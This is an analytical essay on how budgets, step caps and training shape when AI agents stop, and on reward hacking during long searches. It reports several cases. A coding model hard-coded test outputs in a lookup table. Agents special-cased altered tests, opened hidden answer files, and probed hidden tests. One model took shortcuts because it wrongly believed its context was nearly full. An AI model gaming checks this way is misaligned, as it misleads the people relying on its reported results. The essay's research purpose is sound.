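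Liu and colleagues also tested the tracker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, where the cap was a much tighter constraint. With a cap of 50 tool calls and no tracker, Gemini 3 Flash Preview used an average of 46 calls and solved 36.8% of the tasks. With the tracker, it used about the same number of calls and solved 55.4%. When the cap was raised to 70, it solved 63.0% without the tracker and 70.0% with it.

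The gain at 50 calls may be large because an agent unaware of its cap often gets cut off before it finishes the repair, while one that sees the count can finish in time. Both the cap and the agent's knowledge of it affected results on these tasks, but on the search questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy depended much less on the cap once it was above 30.

Another experiment tried to keep the search agent from stopping. Whenever the agent proposed an answer, the harness told it that it still had budget and should explore other sources, until the agent gave five responses in a row without using a tool. The extra prompting improved accuracy at first, but the gains then leveled off. With the tracker, accuracy rose further before the agent stopped using tools.

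The harness had just told the agent that budget remained when it made its final refusals to continue, so ignorance of the budget can't fully explain them. The agent had either become satisfied with its answer or run out of ideas. Even an agent that knows it can continue eventually stops making calls, although Liu and colleagues describe a lack of budget awareness as the main bottleneck for ordinary agents.

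Liu and colleagues also built BATS, a system that adds explicit planning and checks every proposed answer. In one test on Chinese-language questions, it could stop as soon as an answer passed the check. As the budget rose from 3 calls per tool to 200, it used more calls, and its accuracy rose from 29.8% to 37.4%. The plain agent leveled off at 30.7% with a budget of 30. They prompted the checker to continue or change course depending on the remaining budget, so the result doesn't show that the model would adjust this way unprompted.

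### A coding agent that expected to run out of room

An agent can also misjudge its budget. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that after engineers switched the company's coding agent, Devin, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model summarized its progress and was quicker to settle on a fix as it approached the end of its context window.

The model sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was near the end of its context window, although it had plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model's estimates of how many tokens it had left were very precise but consistently too low.

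The engineers first tried to correct the behavior with instructions. A reminder at the start of the prompt wasn't enough, so they added another at the end. They got good results by switching on a test version of the model with a million-token window and capping its use at 200,000 tokens. The model then appeared to have plenty of room left, even near the cap, and the engineers reported that it stopped rushing.

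In the search experiment without a count, the cap rose but the agent got no running update on its budget. This case is almost the reverse, because the agent's apparent budget rose fivefold while the usable amount stayed at 200,000 tokens, the size of the model's ordinary window. If switching on the larger window changed nothing else about the model, its belief about the remaining space caused the shortcuts.

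Cognition's report contains no measurements of this effect. Its figure of a 12% improvement covers the whole rebuild of Devin, and the company was promoting its own product. The report also covers a model from September 2025, and later models may behave differently.

The engineers saw other signs that the model adapted to its estimate of the available context. It ran more tool calls in parallel early in the window and became more cautious near the end. It also wrote longer notes to itself when the window was shorter, and sometimes used more tokens on these notes than on solving the problem.

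### Countdowns that developers can set

The developer's service may provide a model with information about its context window. *Claude Context Window*, a guide published by the company Fast.io, explains that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 receive the window's total size at the start of a conversation and an update after each tool call.

Anthropic's task budgets let developers set a separate figure for the countdown, which covers everything in the agent's loop, including reasoning, tool calls, tool results and output. Anthropic says the feature is meant to help the model prioritize and "finish gracefully" as the budget runs down. It is in beta. An earlier version of the guide lists Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a later one uses Opus 5.5 in its sample code.

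In that sample, Anthropic sets the countdown to 64,000 tokens for the whole task, while the hard limit is 128,000 output tokens for a single response. A model that treated the countdown as a hard cap would work as if the run had to end much sooner than it does. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies, offers the same setting.

Anthropic's platform also lets developers set an enforced maximum cost for an agent session, as Avilla (2026) explains in *Budgets*. When spending reaches that amount, the platform pauses the session, and the developer can raise, lower or remove the cap. Avilla wants a cap because an unattended agent might retry an unreliable test until morning.

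### Separating the stated budget from the cap

An experiment that raises the cap and the stated budget together can't show which one changed the agent's behavior unless other evidence separates them. In the aircraft task, doubling the time limit from four hours to eight added 14 points, but Opus had left most of its original four hours unused. Raising the cap without telling Opus would therefore have changed nothing in the four-hour runs.

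In the aircraft runs, telling agents they had extra time helped more than actually giving it to them. Promising eight hours but stopping the agent after four would probably have kept much of the benefit, because 38 of the 48 runs would have ended exactly as they did and only the other ten would have been cut short.

This kind of reasoning doesn't work for GPT-6 Astra's results, because it worked almost to the end of every limit, where the announced deadline and the cap coincided. It may have used the time because the instructions allowed it, or because it would have kept improving its work until something stopped it. Cole and colleagues did not test whether it would continue past an announced limit that the harness didn't enforce.

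The same uncertainty affects the experiment on step caps by Lai and colleagues. If Gemini 3.8 Flash was told the higher cap, it may have planned a more thorough investigation from the first step. Its higher pass rate would then reflect both the stated cap and the extra steps.

A complete experiment needs four conditions, with a low and a high cap each paired with a low and a high stated budget. The two conditions in which the cap and the stated budget differ provide most of the information.

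The effect of changing a setting depends on whether the enforced cap or the stated budget is limiting the agent. Opus worked on an aircraft for about an hour when told it had four, though nothing enforced that limit, and for almost nine hours when told it had sixteen.

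## How training sets the point at which an agent stops

Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question whether Liu and colleagues capped it at 30 or 100, and only 0.8% of questions took more than 50. Something other than the cap therefore determined when it stopped. Training is a likely cause, because a model trained under a limit can keep the resulting habit after the limit is removed.

In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many tasks, score each attempt, or episode, with a number called the reward, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. They can limit the length of episodes by ending each one after a fixed number of steps, or by subtracting from the reward for each extra step or token.

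### A toy stopping rule

Suppose an agent earns a reward R for solving a task and loses c for every step it takes. Another step is worth taking only if the chance that it solves the task is greater than c/R. Suppose also that the first step has an 8% chance of success and that this chance halves every 10 steps, because the agent tries its best ideas first. After t steps without success, the chance for the next one is

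p(t) = 0.08 × 2^(−t/10)

If c/R is 1%, the chance falls to that level after 30 steps (from 8% to 4%, 2% and then 1%), and the agent does best to stop there. If c/R is 0.25%, it does best to stop at step 50. If the agent learned this rule in training and an operator deploys it with a cap of 200 steps, it will still stop at step 30 or step 50. Raising the cap to 2,000 would not change that.

Stopping early lowers this agent's success rate only slightly. It solves the task 66% of the time if it stops at step 30, 69% at step 50, and 70.5% if it uses all 200 steps.

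Real models also show diminishing returns. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two models on 60 competition mathematics problems with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. The gain from each additional 500 tokens shrank as the budget grew, and accuracy fell beyond 12,000 tokens. The toy case leaves out this decline because an extra step there can be wasted but can't make a correct answer wrong. The two models reasoned without tools, so they couldn't gather new information as an agent can.

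The rule depends on the agent's estimate of its chances. An agent that estimates them at twice their true value, as the overoptimistic models that Lin and colleagues tested might, stops ten steps late.

### What a length penalty does

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, published a reward of this kind for a small reasoning model that answers mathematics problems without tools. They added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each of 40,000 problems, drawing the number at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

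r = 1[correct] − α × |target length − actual length|

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 0.0003, so a correct answer that misses its target by 500 tokens gets a reward of 0.85. Past the target, another 100 tokens lower the reward by 0.03. Like another step in the toy rule, they are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by enough to offset that loss, which here means more than three percentage points.

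Below the target, the incentive is reversed, and the model gets a higher reward for continuing to write even if it already has the answer. This reward can therefore train a model to keep working as well as to stop, and the resulting long answers could look like a drive to keep improving.

After 700 rounds of training, the average answer length on mathematics problems was within about 3% of the target. Answers that were too long and too short partly cancel out in that average, but not in the root-mean-square error, which was 18%. The average missed the target by 21% on general reasoning tests and 41% on general knowledge tests, so the model's control of length carried over to unfamiliar questions but became less precise.

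Aggarwal and Welleck then trained the model for another 120 rounds to treat the number as a maximum:

r = 1[correct] × clip(α × (target length − actual length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 0.5 if it uses exactly the permitted length, 1 if it is at least 1,667 tokens shorter, and 0 if it is at least 1,667 tokens over. The new version often outperformed the first with as few as half the tokens, because it used fewer on easy problems.

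However, this formula gives the model little reason to abandon a hard problem, since a wrong answer earns zero at any length. Once the model has used its permitted length, another 100 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise a 90% chance of being right by almost six percentage points. With a 5% chance, a rise of 0.3 points is enough. A model trained this way could be brief on easy problems and very persistent on ones it will probably fail.

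The Korean company Naver used both rewards in a much larger project, according to its *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025). To control the length of the model's reasoning in practical use, its engineers trained the model for about 300 rounds with the first reward and 100 with the second, using limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

In both projects, the prompt stated the length, so the model learned to follow a stated number. Claude Opus 5.5 similarly spread its work over whatever time limit Cole and colleagues gave it. Training with many different stated budgets could produce that behavior, but so could a general tendency to follow instructions, and the behavior alone doesn't show how Anthropic trained the model.

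### Training web agents under a step cap

Unlike a penalty, a cap doesn't reduce the agent's reward for steps taken below the limit, so the agent has no direct incentive to finish sooner. The cap affects which episodes succeed, and therefore which behavior the model learns to repeat.

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) kept only the successful episodes and trained the model to imitate the actions in them. In the toy case, an agent that never gave up would solve the task within 10 steps in 46% of episodes and within 200 steps in 70.5%. Capping training episodes at 10 steps would remove about a third of the successes reached within 200 steps, and the model would never see an example of an agent succeeding after step 10.

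A low step cap may also make stopping more common in the training data. A successful episode normally ends with the agent's command to stop and submit its answer, so if no episode can exceed five steps, that command makes up at least a fifth of the actions the model imitates.

Shen and colleagues tested a web agent based on Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model. Their first test, before any extra training, used 62 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built on copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. Most tasks take about six steps, and the cap was 30. The agent passed 23.8% of the tasks, and at least 28% when the harness asked it to think again each time it claimed to be done. It had therefore sometimes stopped too soon, with plenty of steps left.

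In one experiment, separate agents were trained with caps of 5, 10 and 20 steps. The agent with a cap of 5 improved quickly at first, but its success rate fell as training continued. It often still stopped prematurely when tested with a much higher cap, although the experiment doesn't show how much of this tendency was there before training.

Shen and colleagues attribute the falling success rate to overfitting, since a low cap leaves fewer and shorter successful episodes to learn from. The agent with a cap of 20 instead learned slowly, and early in training it picked up habits such as going back a page or trying random links, because these actions had appeared in some successful episodes.

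Their solution was to raise the cap during training. In the version they chose, the cap starts at 10 steps, rises in multiples of 10 to 30, and stays there. They tested this on all 812 WebArena tasks and on 427 tasks from WebVoyager, which uses real websites. The table compares it with fixed caps. The last column shows how the average number of steps on a separate set of 78 WebVoyager tasks changed during training.

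| Cap during training | Passed, WebVoyager | Passed, WebArena | Steps per run during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 55.8% | 18.3% | – |
| 10 throughout | 59.1% | 23.8% | Fell steadily |
| 30 throughout | 45.2% | 19.0% | Rose sharply early on |
| Rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% | Fell at first, then rose when the cap reached 30 |

Raising the cap during training gave the best results, improving on the untrained agent by 9.0 percentage points on WebVoyager and 7.8 on WebArena. Most of the WebArena gain did not require longer episodes, since training with a fixed cap of 10 produced 5.5 of those points. With a cap of 30 from the beginning, the agent explored aimlessly and did worse on WebVoyager than it had without training.

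One WebVoyager task shows how the extra steps could help. The agent had to find the baking temperature in an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and 50 reviews. Early in training, it kept returning to the first recipe it had found. After training with longer episodes, it went back to the list and tried other recipes until one met all the conditions. The agent also wrote less reasoning before each action as its runs grew longer, so its token use didn't necessarily grow in proportion to its steps.

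The habit of exploring sometimes hurt performance. The agent trained with a rising cap passed 48% of Amazon tasks and 45% of GitHub tasks, compared with 74% and 71% for the agent trained with a fixed cap of 10. Shen and colleagues found that the rising-cap agent sometimes searched the wider web when the site's own filters would have been enough.

These results come from one small model, and another model labeled which training episodes had succeeded. Its labels matched those of WebArena's evaluator 88.9% of the time, so some of the episodes the agent was trained to imitate were probably failures.

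### Moderation that comes from training

When an agent stops early because of its training, its restraint is hard to classify as either imposed or its own. Someone outside the agent set the limit, but after training the agent keeps the habit in any harness, without an operator enforcing it. In deployment, the restraint is the agent's own, and an evaluator who raises the cap would correctly conclude that the agent stops by itself.

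More training can still change the habit. In the toy case, further training at a c/R of 0.25% would move the stopping point from step 30 to step 50. In the experiment with the rising cap, runs likewise became shorter while the cap was low and longer once it was high. Asking the agent to think again also helped less as training progressed, which suggests that training had made it less likely to quit early. The cap rose quickly in this experiment, so it is unclear whether a more established habit would change as easily.

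Further training can remove this kind of moderation. A developer might do so by accident while training the next version to handle longer projects. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can train the model further and change when it stops.

It also matters what exactly the agent has learned. Two agents might both stop at step 30 after the training in the toy case. One compares its chance of success with a learned cost per step, and the other has simply learned to finish at around step 30. They behave differently on new tasks:

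| New task | Agent that weighs its chances | Agent that has learned a step count |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | Stops at step 30 | Stops at step 30 |
| First step has a 16% chance of success | Stops at step 40 | Stops at step 30 |
| Chance halves every 20 steps | Stops at step 60 | Stops at step 30 |

The first agent stops early only if its prospects get worse. If it finds a new lead at step 29 that restores its chance of success to 8%, it will continue for about another 30 steps. If new leads keep appearing, it may continue until it reaches the cap. Forcepoint's simulated research agent was in that situation because its source kept suggesting further topics.

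The web agent trained with a rising cap seems closer to the first type. Shen and colleagues observed that it took direct routes through simple tasks and explored more on complicated ones, which a fixed step count wouldn't explain. They didn't test whether it would stop on a task where new possibilities kept appearing.

### Short training runs and long-term goals

The length of training episodes might influence an agent's goals as well as how long it works. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, made an argument of this kind in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026. He was giving his own opinion, not Google's.

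Shah was responding to the worry that developers will accidentally train AI systems to deceive them, and that the systems will then seek power. He accepts the first part and thinks it may even be likely. But he expects developers to run reinforcement learning on episodes that last "a week or a month at most", rather than a year. He thinks a system trained this way would learn to take any opportunity, including reward hacking, that leads to a high score by the end of the episode.

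Taking over the world makes sense as a means to an end only for a system with goals much longer-term than getting a high score by next week. Shah sees no reason to expect training on short episodes to produce such goals by default. He knows of no argument that rules out deception learned on short tasks carrying over to long ones, so he considers this plausible, though he doesn't expect it.

The reward alone can't settle which goal training produces. Suppose one system's only goal is a high score this week, while another has a ten-year goal and predicts that a low score would lead its developers to change it. Both have reason to score well, so the reward may not distinguish them. Shah's argument therefore depends on training being more likely to produce the simpler, short-term goal.

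Developers now build models for very long runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models whose actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks". If training episodes are becoming equally long, a limit of a week is out of date.

That figure comes from the interview's host, Wiblin, whose summary said developers were using episodes of "a week at most". Shah's upper limit was a month, so training episodes of two or three weeks would still fit his claim. OpenAI also doesn't say how long its training episodes were. An agent trained on shorter episodes might still keep going for weeks in deployment, just as a person can apply skills from short exercises to a long project.

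The objection is stronger as a prediction. Shah recorded the interview in December 2025, and his argument gets weaker as episodes grow from weeks to months. He doesn't say how long episodes would have to be for long-term goals to become the default expectation, so it is hard to know what evidence would change the conclusion.

Episode length may also be the wrong measure. An agent could run a simulated company through ten years in an afternoon and receive a reward based on the company's value in the final year. The episode would be short, but the agent would have practiced giving up immediate gains for ones that come years later in the simulation. It is also unclear whether this training would generalize to planning over real years.

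Even if Shah is right, short training episodes don't make an agent do less. An agent whose only goal is a high score at the end of the week could work until the last minute and cheat to raise it. His argument is about how far ahead the agent's goals reach, and an agent with short-term goals can still use every step its harness allows.

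## Reward hacking as attempts and search steps increase

Making more attempts can give a worse result even when the model isn't trying to cheat. This can happen whenever someone keeps the highest-scoring attempt and the score is a flawed measure of quality. For example, if an automatic grader slightly overrates long answers, the highest-scoring of 16 answers will probably be good, but the highest-scoring of a million may just be extremely long.

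### Choosing the best of n answers

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Human ratings for the huge number of answers in the study would have cost too much, so the researchers used a grading model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and trained smaller graders to imitate it. For each request, a language model wrote n answers. The researchers kept the answer that a small grader scored highest and checked how the large grader scored it.

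The results fit this formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

d = √KL

true reward = d(a − b × d)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the chosen answers differ from what the model usually writes. It is zero for a single answer and grows slowly with n, by about 0.7 per doubling once n is large. The constant a sets how quickly selection helps at first, and b sets how quickly the grader's flaws reduce the gain. An average answer has a true reward of zero.

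The table uses the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

True reward peaks at d = a/2b = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. Generating a million answers, about 700 times as many, loses nearly a fifth of the gain. The small grader's score keeps rising, so anyone looking only at that score would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000, so the last row goes beyond what they tested.

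Random errors in the grader can't produce this decline by themselves. If a score is the sum of true quality and equally large random noise, both following a bell curve, then true quality rises by half a point on average for each extra point of score, so the chosen answers keep improving. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the small grader's training data. For example, a grader trained on answers where longer ones were usually better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

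Better graders weaken the effect. In these experiments, b shrank as the small grader was made larger. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiments with newer models and fitted a law that also accounts for how much preference data the grader was trained on.

The decline comes entirely from how answers are selected, since the model writes the same kinds of answers whether n is 1 or a million. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to game the grader deliberately, and warned that the formula might not hold for models that could.

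A coding agent that runs its tests after every change also works toward a flawed measure, but it sees each result and can use it to design its next attempt.

### Visible and hidden tests in SpecBench

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write 30 programs from scratch. The reference versions range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

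The agent receives a specification and a suite of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. A hidden suite checks the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test may need all three in one query. Each task has on average 59 visible and 93 hidden tests, and the reference program passes them all. The measure of reward hacking is

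gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The researchers ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models, for roughly 2,000 runs. An outer program called the agent repeatedly. One search step is a whole session of up to 10 minutes, or 20 for compilers, so it can contain many passes through the agent's loop. The outer program used one of three strategies:

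- AIDE, which some of the same researchers developed, keeps a tree of versions. At each step it picks the most promising version and has the agent improve or debug it, or it starts a new draft.
- Linear improves a single version again and again and returns the last one. It is based on Huntley's restart loop.
- Autoresearch also works along a single line but keeps whichever version has passed the most visible tests.

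Longer search did not remove the gap. Zhao and colleagues found that the average gap in the middle half of the runs, which excludes the extremes, stayed above zero at every step. OpenCode had the largest average gap for most of the search. Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps, which clearly widened in later steps. Severe gaps, measured at the 90th percentile (the level that one run in ten exceeds), persisted throughout the search and often grew.

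With AIDE and Linear, the middle of the distribution widened after longer search and the 90th percentile stayed high. With Autoresearch, the middle stayed flatter but never reached zero. This is surprising given the best-of-n result, because Linear doesn't select among versions, while Autoresearch selects only on the visible score. Some of the widening under Linear must therefore come from how the agent revises its code. Autoresearch may look flat because a version that passes every visible test is hard to replace.

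No strategy was best for every agent. Codex did best on the hidden tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch, whereas OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points with all three.

One run shows how extra search can replace a good result with a bad one. Codex, asked to write a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its compiler recognized each of these programs and produced the stored output, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

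Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE chose the table, an exploit Codex wrote later, because it scored higher on the visible tests. If the search had ended before Codex wrote the table, the user would have received a better compiler.

Deliberate exploits like this one were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts didn't work together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.

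### What the gap measures

That database could simply be bad engineering. Hidden tests that combine features are harder to pass, so a program will usually pass a smaller share of them than of the visible tests, even if the agent didn't game the visible ones. Suppose an agent gets each feature right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and each hidden test combines five features. The program would pass 95% of the visible tests and 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the hidden ones, a gap of 18 points.

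Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision for a different project. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the gap came from invalid programs it should have rejected. Nobody had developed this compiler against SpecBench's visible tests, so gaming those tests can't explain the gap.

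Zhao and colleagues still count the case as reward hacking because the compiler's developers had relied on another test suite that contained only valid programs. But by that definition, an agent is reward hacking whenever it overlooks a requirement that the tests don't cover.

Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, which also suggests that the gap largely reflects skill. All the models did about equally well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did worse on the hidden tests. If deliberate exploits caused most of the gap, we might expect stronger models to have larger gaps, since they should be better at finding exploits.

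Zhao and colleagues then let agents see tests that combine features. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could evidently do the work when the tests required it. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), another benchmark, gives a rough idea of how often such a gap involves cheating. Three coding agents attempted 154 difficult programming problems with some of the tests hidden. Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Human reviewers judged seven of them to be reward hacking and three to be shortcuts that worked for only some inputs. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

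Hidden tests also miss some problems. Claude Code submitted three shortcut solutions that passed both suites because the tests did not cover the inputs on which the solutions failed.

The gap can widen even as the program improves. If the share of visible tests passed rises from 50% to 100% while the share of hidden tests passed rises from 40% to 60%, the gap grows from 10 points to 40. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the sign of over-optimization as a measured score that rises while independently assessed performance falls, and recommends reporting both. SpecBench's step-by-step curves show only the gap, so they are evidence that visible scores can overstate quality more as the search goes on, but not that longer search usually lowers quality.

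### A hundred steps of optimization

An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix to Zhao and colleagues' paper, compared different numbers of steps directly. Three models tried to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, in 43 tasks with 100 steps each. The agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation, and the researchers separately measured how fast a full model trained using the kernel.

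After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a faster kernel was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with faster training. After 100 steps, the gap was 57.8 points. The researchers interpret this as a sign that most of the legitimate gains come from the early steps, while later gains come increasingly from exploiting the measure.

Some of these cases are probably real improvements. If a kernel takes up 5% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only 2.6% faster, and a little extra overhead could cancel that out. The study would then label a faster kernel as reward hacking. The label also covers actual exploits, such as switching off a calculation that training needs.

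Prompting the agents to look for hacking in their own search history didn't reliably reduce it. On the kernel tasks, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 61.5% when the harness prompted them after a random 15% of steps, but it didn't fall at 10% or 20%. The drop may be partly chance, since 15% has no obvious advantage over 20%. On a second set of tasks, prompting after each improvement coincided with a rise in the hacking rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

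More search doesn't always lead to more hacking. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a search procedure repeatedly rewrote the agents' harness and selected agents by a numeric grade. Later agents in the resulting line hacked less often on 38 combinations of kernel and training task that weren't used for selection. It may have helped that the researchers kept the score each agent worked toward separate from the grade used to select agents. They could not tell which rewrites caused the decrease.

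### A ten-minute limit and two opposite guesses

EvilGenie's agents had ten minutes per problem and could easily cheat by reading or editing the visible tests. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the researchers found clear reward hacking in 0.7% of Codex's runs, 2.1% of Claude Code's and 0.7% of Gemini CLI's. Claude Code also submitted partial shortcuts in 20.7% of its runs. The other nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. On these, the rates of clear reward hacking were 44% for Codex, 33% for Claude Code and 22% for Gemini CLI, but with only nine problems, one run changes a rate by 11 percentage points.

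Gabor and colleagues guess that more time could either increase or reduce hacking. Agents might hack more because ten minutes may be too short for them to realize that they can't solve a problem. But an agent that first hard-codes a few answers could also use the extra time to find a real solution, which would reduce hacking.

Some of the researchers' observations fit each guess. After Claude Code hard-coded answers, it often tried to write a genuine solution. But the researchers suspect that it cut more corners than Gemini because it made many quick edits, each followed by a reminder that tests were still failing. A longer run would bring more of those reminders.

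In their results, GPT-5 hacked at similar rates at medium reasoning effort in Codex and at high effort in a second harness. This is only weak evidence that effort makes no difference, because the harness changed along with the effort and there were few hacks.

Higher effort can also mean more attempts. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents had four hours to improve a learning algorithm. Codex evaluated its work a median of 4 times at the lowest effort setting and 16 times at the highest. An experimenter who finds more hacking at high effort therefore has to check whether the agent became more willing to exploit the score or just measured its work more often.

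### Extra submissions on impossible tasks

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions imply that a function should return 2, but the altered test requires 3. The agent is told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so every pass is cheating and there is no need to distinguish it from bad engineering.

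In one version of the tasks, the researchers changed a single expected value, and in the other they added a test that conflicts with an existing one. The table gives cheating rates on SWE-bench software repairs for the version with the conflicting test.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one submission, with feedback | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |
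| Option to stop and ask for human help | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Less strict instructions | GPT-5 | 54% | 66% |
| Less strict instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% |

Letting agents make up to ten submissions raised the cheating rate by five percentage points and the pass rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%.

The increase is small compared with what independent attempts would produce. If each submission had an independent 33% chance of cheating, about 98% of runs would include a cheat within ten submissions. So in most runs, the agent seems either to cheat on its first submission or not to cheat at all. The agent could also run the tests itself before submitting, so its first submission may have come after many failures.

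The option to stop had a much larger effect on the two OpenAI models. Without it, the harness required agents to continue for a fixed number of turns, so some of their cheating may have come from having no accepted way to give up. A harness that rejects a stop may leave cheating as an agent's only option on a task it can't complete honestly.

The new option also came with an instruction to use it when agents found errors in the task, and that reminder may have helped. The option made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1.

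The exact rates on the SWE-bench tasks are uncertain. A later study, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), excluded 54 of 348 tasks with one changed value and 66 of 348 with conflicting tests, mostly because the altered test file no longer ran. When the file is broken, an agent can't pass by changing only its own code, and one that repairs the file may pass without meaning to cheat.

### Cheating in the first few turns

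*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested more recent models on ImpossibleBench's other set of tasks, which come from programming contests. Agents had up to 30 turns and three submissions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. All the cheating occurred on tasks with one changed value, where Sonnet's rate was 43%. The agents cheated by writing code that treated the altered test as a special case.

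These agents cheated early. The median of the 55 cheats in this part of the study came at turn 4, and in 16 of them the agent had written the special case before running any test. The number of failed tests in a row predicted cheating no better than chance, which does not support the explanation that repeated failure led the agents to cheat. Ghosh decided on this analysis after collecting the data and describes it as exploratory.

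In this setting, a larger budget would probably have added little cheating. An agent that passes early by cheating stops on its own after a few turns, with most of its budget unused. An analyst who takes short runs as a sign of restraint would mistake this cheating for good behavior.

### Shortcuts that take time to find

The contest tasks put the shortcut in plain view, but *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) hid it. The paper gave agents text-based games and a simulated file system that contained a file with the answer. The software recorded a hack if the agent opened that file.

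Three models that had shown hacking in this setup each played 20 series of ten Wordle games, with all earlier games still in context. They often played several games before their first hack, but after that they almost always hacked again. Finding the file takes exploration, but once the agent knows where it is, opening it again takes almost no effort. This is a simpler explanation than Roth and colleagues' description of hacking as "addictive".

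A longer run gives these agents more chances to hack, and they hack more often after the first time. An evaluator who stopped after two games would therefore underestimate how often they hack across ten games. Two other models never hacked in this setup.

Roth and colleagues also found that a tighter budget can increase hacking. Most models hacked more often when they had fewer guesses in Wordle. The same happened when the researchers made two other games harder by adding disks or shuffling the pieces more. An agent that can win honestly has less reason to look for the answer file, so extra guesses could reduce hacking even as they lengthen the game. Each combination of model, game and difficulty had only ten runs, so the rates are rough.

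Zhong and colleagues found the opposite relationship between difficulty and cheating. Agents cheated more on impossible tasks whose original versions were easy. But no task in their benchmark could be solved honestly, so an easier original didn't make an honest attempt more likely to succeed. It may just have meant the agent had less code to understand before it could cheat.

Hacking can also increase on longer tasks for reasons unrelated to how long the agent has been working. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), tasks are chains of up to seven parts. Hacking was rare in chains of one or two parts, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then leveled off. The agent can check its own results in the first four parts but not in the fifth and sixth, which depend on hidden data or on values that the grader recalculates. The jump at five may therefore reflect a change in the type of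 work rather than in the agent after a long run.

### Cheating in curves of success against budget

METR (2026) shows how cheating affects capability measurements. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and measured the model's time horizon, this time at a 50% success rate instead of 80%.

METR says a model cheats when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. An agent that is allowed more submissions has more chances to probe the tests this way.

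| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest. When AISI raised the token budget twentyfold, the time horizons it measured on cyber tasks grew six- or sevenfold. The two organizations measured different skills at different success rates, but the comparison suggests that how evaluators treat cheating can affect the estimate as much as a very large change in budget.

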